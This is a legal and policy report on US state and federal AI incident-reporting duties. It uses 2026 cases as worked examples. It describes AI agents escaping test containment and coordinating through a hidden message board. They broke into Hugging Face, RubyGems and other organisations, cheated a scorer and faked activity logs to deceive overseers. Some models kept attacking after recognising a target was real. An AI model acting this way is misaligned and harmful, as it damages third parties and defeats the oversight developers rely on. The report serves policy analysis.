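# Reporting Duties and Legal Liability for Developers Who Reveal or Release Dangerous AI Capabilities

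## What does it mean to reveal or release a dangerous AI capability, and which kinds of law apply?

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system, such as autonomous hacking or substantial help in making a biological weapon, that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or nobody controlled it. The companies that build the most powerful models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, test for such abilities and sometimes find them. Several kinds of law determine what they must then tell a government and what legal risks they take by publishing the finding or offering the model to others. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted statutes for frontier developers (companies that train models using computing power above a legal threshold), though not all of these were in force in early December 2026. Where no AI statute applies, older laws on hacking,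 weapons, exports, defective products and unfair business practices may apply.

### Four situations

The words "reveal" and "release" cover situations that the law treats quite differently.

Sometimes a test reveals a dangerous capability in a model that nobody outside the company can use. OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation, for example, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. The evaluation runs without the filters that normally block hacking, to see the most the model can do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had together solved 700 of the 898 tasks before the events of July 2026. At first only the developer knows what such a test found. Whether it must tell anyone else depends mainly on the new frontier-AI statutes.

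A release gives others access to the model itself. The developer can offer the model as a service, keeping it on its own computers, where it can filter requests, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights, the numerical parameters that determine the model's behaviour, for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that open weights cannot be recalled because copies circulate indefinitely, that users can strip out the safeguards at little cost, and that licence terms forbidding misuse are hard to enforce. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, encountered the difference between the two kinds of release while investigating an attack on its own servers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the commercial AI services it tried first refused to process the attack logs because their filters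 could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then processed the logs with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. An attacker could presumably have used the model in the same way. Releases raise questions of product liability and consumer protection, and sometimes of export control.

A paper, talk or demonstration can reveal a capability without giving anyone the model. OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 how the company's agents had taken over an internal software service, and showed slides of the agents' reasoning, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). An agent is a model set up to take actions, such as running programs, over many steps. Such a talk warns defenders but may also instruct attackers. To stop it, an American government would have to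 overcome the constitutional protection of speech.

An AI system can also harm outsiders without anyone telling it to act, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Any disclosure then comes after the harm, and the relevant laws are those on hacking and compensation for injury.

### Capability and incident

Most reporting laws depend on the difference between a capability and an incident. A capability is something a system can do, while an incident is an event in which the system caused harm or escaped control, or someone compromised it.

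Either can exist without the other. A model that solves hundreds of hacking tasks inside a sealed test has shown a capability, and nothing has happened that most people would call an incident. Conversely, when Anthropic's models got into three real organisations during tests in 2026, they used basic methods and found no complex flaws, so the events were serious while the ability on display was fairly ordinary. The entry for those events in the OECD's public monitor, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), carries the label "incident or hazard" because of the unauthorised access that occurred. (The monitor's labels are not the OECD's official views.)

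The choice between the two triggers is largely about timing. A duty to report capabilities would give the authority earlier notice than a duty to report incidents, which applies once something has gone wrong. But someone would have to decide how much capability is enough to report, and that is much harder than deciding whether a break-in took place.

Events inside the developer's own network are hard to classify. If an agent gets out of its test environment and damages only the company that built it, the event is an incident in the ordinary sense because the agent has escaped control, but a particular statute may define reportable events more narrowly.

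### The legal vocabulary

A duty to report is a legal obligation to tell a particular authority about certain kinds of events or facts, usually by a deadline and with a penalty for failing to do so. A company's blog post about its own failures may be voluntary, and even a frank one may not satisfy a duty to report.

Civil liability means that a court can order a defendant to pay money or change its conduct when an injured party or a government sues. Criminal liability means that the state can prosecute an offence and punish those convicted. Civil and criminal proceedings can run at the same time. PPC Land (2026) reported that Florida's attorney general filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported a separate criminal investigation in Florida into whether ChatGPT played a role in a 2025 mass shooting.

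Most crimes, and many civil claims, also require a certain mental state, which lawyers call *mens rea*. The states form a ladder, and a company testing a hacking agent could stand on any rung of it:

- **Intent** is acting in order to bring the result about. The staff point the agent at a stranger's servers.
- **Knowledge** is awareness of what is happening. The staff did not plan the attack, but they can see that the agent is inside someone else's system and they let it run.
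- **Recklessness** is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The staff have watched agents escape before, understand that it could happen again, and start the next test without fixing the problem.
- **Negligence** is failing to take the care a reasonable person would take, and so causing harm. It needs no awareness of the danger. A team that never checked whether its test machines were online would be a candidate.

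Courts have long accepted a doctrine of wilful blindness, under which a person who deliberately avoids confirming a fact may count as knowing it. The law firm Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) applies the doctrine to companies that avoid asking how their agents get results.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm even if it took all reasonable care. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, Jack Nelson, the security chief and deputy general counsel of the software company Ivanti, suggested with some hesitation that AI developers resemble the owner of a tiger who put no lock on the cage. A missing lock is a matter of negligence, but the common law has traditionally held the keeper of a wild animal liable even when the lock was sound. Whether courts will treat AI agents the same way is unsettled, and Florida's complaint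 pleads both negligence and strict liability.

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. If Congress passed a national reporting rule and made it exclusive, California's rule would no longer apply.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company also sells in a version with safeguards. The other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and it did most of what followed. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's later statement that it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the test. Leaving safeguards off is normal practice when measuring the worst a model can do, but it leaves the containment of the test environment as the main protection.

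The containment had been failing for weeks. According to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, the trouble began in May, when agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. By May 26 some had reached the internet against the rules, and around that time an internal team observed both the notes and the forbidden access. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 4 the volume of agent activity knocked the package store offline. Engineers investigated, found that agents had taken administrator control of the store, and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders handling that response did not realize that the agents had been using the store as a message board.

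The agents regained internet access on July 8. On July 9, two of them took control of the machine that hosted their test environment, and one then got past OpenAI's controls on outbound traffic. The escape is therefore usually dated to July 9, which is also when the attack began in the timeline Fortune (2026) drew from Hugging Face's data. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to July 11–13.

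According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single foothold to administrative access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

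OpenAI also invited two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour between July 7 and July 13. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they found 1,200 agents on the message board, which exchanged some 70,000 messages, and 700 that went on to join the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce the test's answers by cheating, and they were looking for details of the automatic scorer so that the cheating would pass. OpenAI says its version of the scorer never checked how an answer had been reached, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. One agent described the attack in its logged reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". No person at OpenAI had directed it, and a court assessing intent or knowledge would look at the people, not the agents.

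Legally, what those people knew and when they knew it matters more than the number of servers. Hugging Face spotted the intruder and removed it without help before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests, KQED reported. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, saying that it had told law enforcement and did not know which model was responsible. On July 17 OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. Two days later an alert went off inside OpenAI, where agents were by then breaking into the company's own systems; they read 956 stored secrets, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. On July 20 OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stashed. Hugging Face had replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating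 the same event. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on July 21.

So there are at least two plausible dates for when OpenAI "knew". It learned on July 20 that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. But some of its staff had known since late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery might start on July 20, but someone arguing that OpenAI was reckless would focus on late May, and on whether what a few engineers had seen counts as the company's knowledge. Whether the break-in was reportable under California law and whether it was a crime are separate questions.

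### What outsiders found, and what other developers disclosed

In late July, OpenAI said that the agents that targeted Hugging Face had also entered four accounts on four other services during the same episode, using exposed credentials, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

Other incidents became public only because outsiders investigated. In September a non-profit, Nightingale Collective, reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had turned a little-known German wiki into a message board. A week later it also traced a May 11 attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, to OpenAI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* describes a flood of malicious packages that forced RubyGems to suspend new sign-ups for several days. According to CNA's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems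 before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident and said its agents had been carrying out benign tasks and retrieving public information. That account is hard to reconcile with the collective's finding that the agents also tried to steal users' access keys, though nobody has established whether they succeeded.

People in the RubyGems community told the researchers that OpenAI had never informed them of the attack. Willison (2026) argues in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that, if this is true, OpenAI either still could not find the attack in its own logs or had found it and not disclosed it. The number of such events is uncertain. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents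 more than 80 times in testing. The lawsuit was filed on November 16, and no court has ruled on it yet.

Other developers disclosed similar incidents. Prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and reported on July 30 that in six of them its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environments. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Meta and Google later gave much less detailed accounts. Meta said that a misconfigured test had let one of its models onto the internet, where it hacked another company, and Google then made a comparable disclosure.

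The models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but carried on, taking credentials and gaining access to several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 convinced itself again that everything around it was staged, then published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

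Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That description fits the research model better than Opus 4.7. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, and its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned.

Anthropic began its search on July 23, identified the three July cases the next day and notified the organisations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had noticed nothing, and they might never have found out if Anthropic had not chosen to look and then tell them.

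## When must a developer report to a US state?

Three US states have enacted laws that require frontier developers to report certain AI incidents to a state authority. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, so neither applied to the break-ins of 2026. All three laws use the same narrow, four-part definition of a reportable incident. A developer can discover a very dangerous capability, or lose control of a model that then attacks another company, and arguably not have to file an incident report with the state.

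### What SB 53 counts as an incident

Coverage depends first on the computing power used to train a model. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer, whether or not they release it. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

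Much of the Act relies on the idea of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
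- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Risks from information already public in much the same form do not count, nor does a fall in the value of a company's shares.

A "critical safety incident", the event that a developer must report, is any of the following:

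1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" in order to subvert its "controls or monitoring". This counts only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and only if the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

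The first and third limbs apply if even one person is injured. But the theft of a model's weights is not reportable if nobody gets hurt, even though the thief could then run the model without safeguards. The second limb, on its natural reading, applies only after the mass casualties or the billion-dollar loss have happened. Only the fourth limb can apply before anyone is harmed. The Act defines neither "loss of control" nor "deceptive techniques".

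Legislators narrowed the reporting duty late in the bill's passage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, lists the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

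A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. Neither deadline applies to a danger outside the four categories of critical safety incident, however imminent it is.

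The report can be very short. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model.

### Duties that apply without an incident

SB 53 also requires disclosures even when nothing has gone wrong. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report needs little more than the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as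 those concerns allow.

A large developer must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does about those that could. This makes the company's promises in the framework enforceable, including those the Act did not require.

Under a separate rule, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its frontier models. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. These summaries are not public.

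A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

Only large developers are liable for the Act's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for them. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so. It is also hard for outsiders to confirm that large developers comply. At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying, according to *California's first AI safety law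 didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment replaced most of the original with California's definitions, and Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with its own act, signed on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

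The table compares the incident-reporting rules in SB 53 as enacted, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and Illinois's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, early December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Enacted; in effect January 1, 2027 | Enacted; in effect January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
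| Coverage | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; "large" above $500 million revenue | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same thresholds |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident (four limbs) | Same four limbs | Same four limbs |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
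| Deadline if life is at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
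| Independent audit | None | None | Annual, from January 1, 2028 |

When the reporting period starts may matter more than how long it lasts. A company in California could argue that it had not "discovered" a critical safety incident until its investigation established that the event met the definition. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to make it reasonable to believe an incident occurred, even if no one there has reached that conclusion.

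Illinois's audits will test whether a large developer has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot tie payment to the result. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The Act also delays the framework requirement to 2028. It sets no later date for incident reports, so that duty appears to begin when the Act takes effect in January 2027.

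New York's new office has the power to make rules, and California has no equivalent. The office may consider additional reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident, if it decides they would help safety and transparency. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that California's SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the Act's annual review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Changing what counts as an incident would take another bill.

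### A test reveals help with a biological weapon

Suppose that in December 2026 a large developer in California tests an unreleased model and finds that it helps people with no training in biology get much further towards making a dangerous pathogen. Nobody has misused the model, and its weights are secure.

This is not a critical safety incident, because there has been no theft, harm or loss of control, and the model has not deceived anyone. Neither the 15-day nor the 24-hour reporting deadline applies. The result would be the same in New York and Illinois if their laws were already in force. Yet the legislature's findings in SB 53 describe timely reporting as a way for the government to respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, and the law's definition of a critical safety incident does not cover the emergence of such capabilities alone.

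The company's other duties might bring the result to the state's attention, but more slowly and less certainly.

The company's framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities and responds to them. If the company has promised to notify a government agency, or to tighten security once a model crosses a biological threshold, it must keep that promise or risk a penalty. The Act does not require the company to promise to notify an agency.

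If the company is already using the model internally, the quarterly summary is the most likely route. That duty covers assessments of risk "resulting from internal use". A serious assessment of internal use would probably have to include the finding, because an employee could misuse the model too. The company could still argue that its test measured a different risk, namely what outside customers might do after release. If the model is sitting unused on a server, there may be no internal use to assess.

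A transparency report is due only when the company releases the model, and giving the model to outside evaluators does not count as release. If the company shelves the model, the public may never learn of the test. But the company cannot meanwhile claim that its models offer no meaningful help with biological weapons, because that would very likely be a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

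A smaller frontier developer with the same result would have even fewer duties. It would not need to have a framework or send quarterly summaries. It would have to publish which languages the model supports when it released the model, but not the finding about pathogens.

### The Hugging Face break-in under the four limbs

The second case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported in September that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose this or its other incidents. At the August 10 hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, had said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

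This is plainly right for three of the four limbs. The first concerns the weights of a frontier model and requires death or injury, and no account of the attack describes an injury or the theft of OpenAI's weights. The third is also not met without an injury, even though "loss of control" fairly describes agents that reached the internet against the rules.

Under the second limb, the harm was far too small, although the agents' conduct matches two kinds of conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk: an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control. Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing. Even if that figure measured its losses, which is doubtful, it would be a tenth of the statutory amount.

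The remaining possible ground for reporting is deception, which depends on four elements. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyzed this ground for the Institute for Law & AI shortly after the attack and found uncertainty at every step.

The first element is whether the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. In July this was hard to tell. Arnold and Llerena noted that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. Evidence published in late August makes the case for deception considerably stronger. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying a record that staff might use to check on the agents is close to deceiving the staff in the ordinary sense. Snow's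 statement to legislators came before those findings.

The deception must also have been used to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. The agents did defeat controls, since they escaped their test environment. A regulator would have to investigate whether the faked logs helped them do so or were meant only to make cheating on the test look legitimate.

The law's exception for evaluations covers deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception against the developer. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the exception probably does not apply, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Some of the earlier message-passing occurred in training runs, which are even harder to describe as evaluations designed to elicit deception.

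OpenAI's best defence would be that the incident did not meet the last element, a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this element the hardest to satisfy, because an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. A regulator could respond that hundreds of agents cooperated, without human direction, to break into a real company's production servers. If that does not demonstrate an increased risk of a very costly cyberattack, it is hard to think of a harmless event that would. The Act gives no baseline for measuring the increase, and no court has interpreted the phrase.

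California would therefore probably conclude that OpenAI had no duty to report. That conclusion is less secure as a reading of the fourth limb than it was in July, and the state has not published a legal analysis that deals with the faked logs. The magazine's description of the trigger, as Newsroom America summarises it, also makes the statutes look narrower than they are. It mentions more than 50 deaths or injuries, $1 billion in damage, or dangerous deception, but omits the two limbs under which a single injury is enough.

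If the fourth limb did apply and the reporting period began on July 20, when OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests, the deadline would have been August 4. OpenAI might argue that the period began later, because it discovered the relevant deception only when investigators examined the logs. Its public post would not have satisfied the duty, because the report must go to the Office of Emergency Services. New York's deadline would have been July 23, or earlier if what staff had seen in May and June already supported a reasonable belief. The outside researchers cannot settle whether it did, because they agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how well the company had investigated and responded.

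Even if the incident-reporting rule did not apply, OpenAI may have had other obligations under SB 53. A large developer's framework must address the risk of models circumventing oversight during internal use, and its quarterly summaries to the state must cover any assessment of that risk. The state may have received a confidential account of the escape in one of those summaries. But SB 53 does not define internal use, and a company could argue that testing a model is different from using it.

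### Should near misses be reportable?

Apart from the deception provision, the state laws do not require developers to report near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. There is a reasonable argument for leaving them out, because an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss a serious one. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

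The worry is realistic for some possible triggers. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks. In one example that Arnold and Llerena cite, a model asked to update a web application produced a screenshot of a fake version instead. A law that covered every deceptive act by a model would require many reports of such behavior, few of which would help prevent a catastrophe. Broad duties may also discourage companies from looking for problems, since a company that does not search its logs has nothing to report. Completing forms is also a poor use of engineers' time while they are still trying to contain an incident.

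One argument for broader triggers is that reporting should inform governments, which know much less than developers about what frontier models can do. If developers must report only after mass casualties, governments will already know about the events from the news. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the fourth limb is circular. A developer must decide whether the model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased before it knows whether to report, yet the report should help answer those questions. They would require developers to report unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security.

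Other industries offer some support. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested after vetoing an earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, describes systems that collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. In American aviation, for example, NASA receives confidential safety reports for the aviation regulator. Such systems can reveal dangers that nobody thought to list in advance, and can expose a weakness shared by several companies before it causes an accident. The comparison is imperfect because the report is mainly concerned with monitoring AI after deployment, whereas the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test involving an unreleased model. Bommasani and colleagues also warn that fragmented systems can cause reporting fatigue. That warning applies even to narrow triggers, since from January one incident may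 require separate reports to authorities in three states.

The break-in gives some idea of what a near-miss rule could achieve. By May 26, an internal team at OpenAI had seen agents break the rules by reaching the internet. If the law had required a report within 15 days, OpenAI would have had to notify California by June 10, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The state might have done nothing, because SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop a test. But to prepare the report, someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what had happened and why, at a time when the company had not yet connected the warning signs.

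Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. OpenAI opposed that bill, but by August 2026 it wanted a stronger SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it asked for mandatory monitoring of models in training or evaluation, to catch conduct that could bypass an outsider's security and compromise the outsider's confidential information. This would be a duty to monitor, not to report, but the wording shows that a reporting trigger can be broader than the current one without depending on the meaning of deception. It is usually possible to tell from logs whether a model entered someone else's system without permission.

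The argument that reports would flood an agency seems weak against a trigger of that kind. Few companies train models above the threshold, and California alleges in its lawsuit a little over 80 losses of control in testing at OpenAI, which an agency could handle as short reports. The number might rise quickly as companies run more agents, which is a reason to match the reporting burden to the incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest immediate notice for the few incidents that need an emergency response, and slower or periodic reports for most others, which companies could aggregate and anonymise. That would also reduce companies' incentive not to look for incidents.

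### What to disclose about internal deployment

The internal-use summaries are already periodic reports, but the statutes barely specify what they must contain, so a company could send a few reassuring sentences. Arnold and Llerena add that a developer has a reason to make fewer or weaker assessments if its duty to report depends on having made one and the law sets no minimum standard for them.

The most detailed proposal for filling the gap comes from Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. They are concerned with models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, including models that the company also sells. Their questions fall under four headings:

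- **Capabilities.** How does the model differ from public ones, particularly where there has been a jump in a field such as hacking? How much of the company's internal computing does it use?
- **Usage.** What tasks does it perform, and does it run for seconds, hours or days without human direction? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- **Safety measures.** What monitoring is in place, and has anyone tested whether the model can consistently fool it?
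- **Governance.** Who has access, which uses are forbidden, and what will the company do if the model behaves in a worrying way?

Honest answers would have been informative in both worked cases. The state could have learned of the pathogen result from answers under the first heading, even without an incident, if the question about jumps in capability included biology. Answers under the third would have shown the Office of Emergency Services whether OpenAI had tested its ability to detect agents evading its controls.

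Charnock and colleagues describe several risks of disclosure. Details of computing use could reveal a company's research strategy, and news that one developer was shifting resources to internal research might push its rivals to do the same. A precise description of monitoring could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, avoid it. They recommend that developers publish only general summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside reviewers. They also suggest updating the benchmark results after each major change to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first, which is close to the states' existing three-month schedule.

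Regulators would then need to be able to act on what they received. New York's office may share the summaries with other government bodies at its discretion. California's Act expressly allows the Office of Emergency Services to forward reports of critical safety incidents to the federal government, but does not expressly allow it to forward summaries of internal use. If a summary revealed a serious biological capability, the state agency holding it might be unsure whether it could tell the federal officials best able to respond.

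## Does US federal law require a dangerous capability to be reported?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute generally requires a developer to tell the government that its AI system has a dangerous capability, and there is no general federal system for reporting AI incidents. CNA reviewed the existing rules in September 2026 and concluded that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly. A duty might arise if there were also a data breach, an effect on investors or harm to consumers, or if industry-specific rules applied.

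### From a compulsory order to a voluntary one

The federal government once required companies to report such information. In Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry and gather information from it for national defence. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure California later adopted, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

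Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. These included tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or replicate itself. If a test showed that a model helped novices make a pathogen, the developer would therefore have had to report the result, even if the model had caused no harm.

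In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make this reporting quarterly. Any company training a model above the threshold, or planning to within six months, would have had to notify the bureau each quarter and then answer its questions, including questions about dangerous capabilities. The bureau never adopted the rule. On January 20, 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, which ended the reporting duty. He could do this alone because Congress had never written the duty into a statute. Critics had also doubted that a law for supplying the armed forces could support a standing system of AI regulation, but no court ruled on the question.

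Trump's own orders at first dealt mostly with deregulation and state laws. One from December 2025 created a Justice Department task force for AI litigation, according to Mondaq's *President Trump signs executive order seeking government review of AI models*. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, brought the government back into testing models, but only with developers' consent. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

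The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order rules out reading this part of it as authority for a mandatory licence or permit. (A separate part tells federal prosecutors to give priority to AI-enabled hacking.)

Unlike the 2023 system, this one bases the designation on hacking ability alone, so a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The government now learns about a model from its own tests, if the developer allows them, whereas Biden's order entitled it to the developer's results.

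The terms that companies have accepted under the White House's AI model evaluation framework are mostly secret. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others met officials at the White House on August 4 and agreed to the framework. Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House has no plans to publish it. The framework may contain a promise to report dangerous findings, but outsiders cannot check.

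The Commerce Department has testing agreements too. It announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic had already submitted models to it. So federal officials probably know a good deal about what the leading models can do, but they depend on the companies' cooperation to stay informed.

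### Reporting laws written for other dangers

Several older laws require companies to report cyber incidents or unsafe products. They can apply to some AI incidents, but rarely to a capability that has not yet caused harm.

Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules require a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company may not unreasonably delay that decision. The rules define an incident as an unauthorised event on, or conducted through, the company's own information systems, so an AI model's high score on a hacking test does not count.

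An AI agent's escape might have to be reported under this rule. If agents broke into their own developer's systems, as OpenAI's did, a listed developer would have to decide whether a reasonable investor would consider the break-in important. Repairs might cost a large company little, but the resulting lawsuits and investigations may be significant. The rule covers Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, but not developers without public-company reporting obligations.

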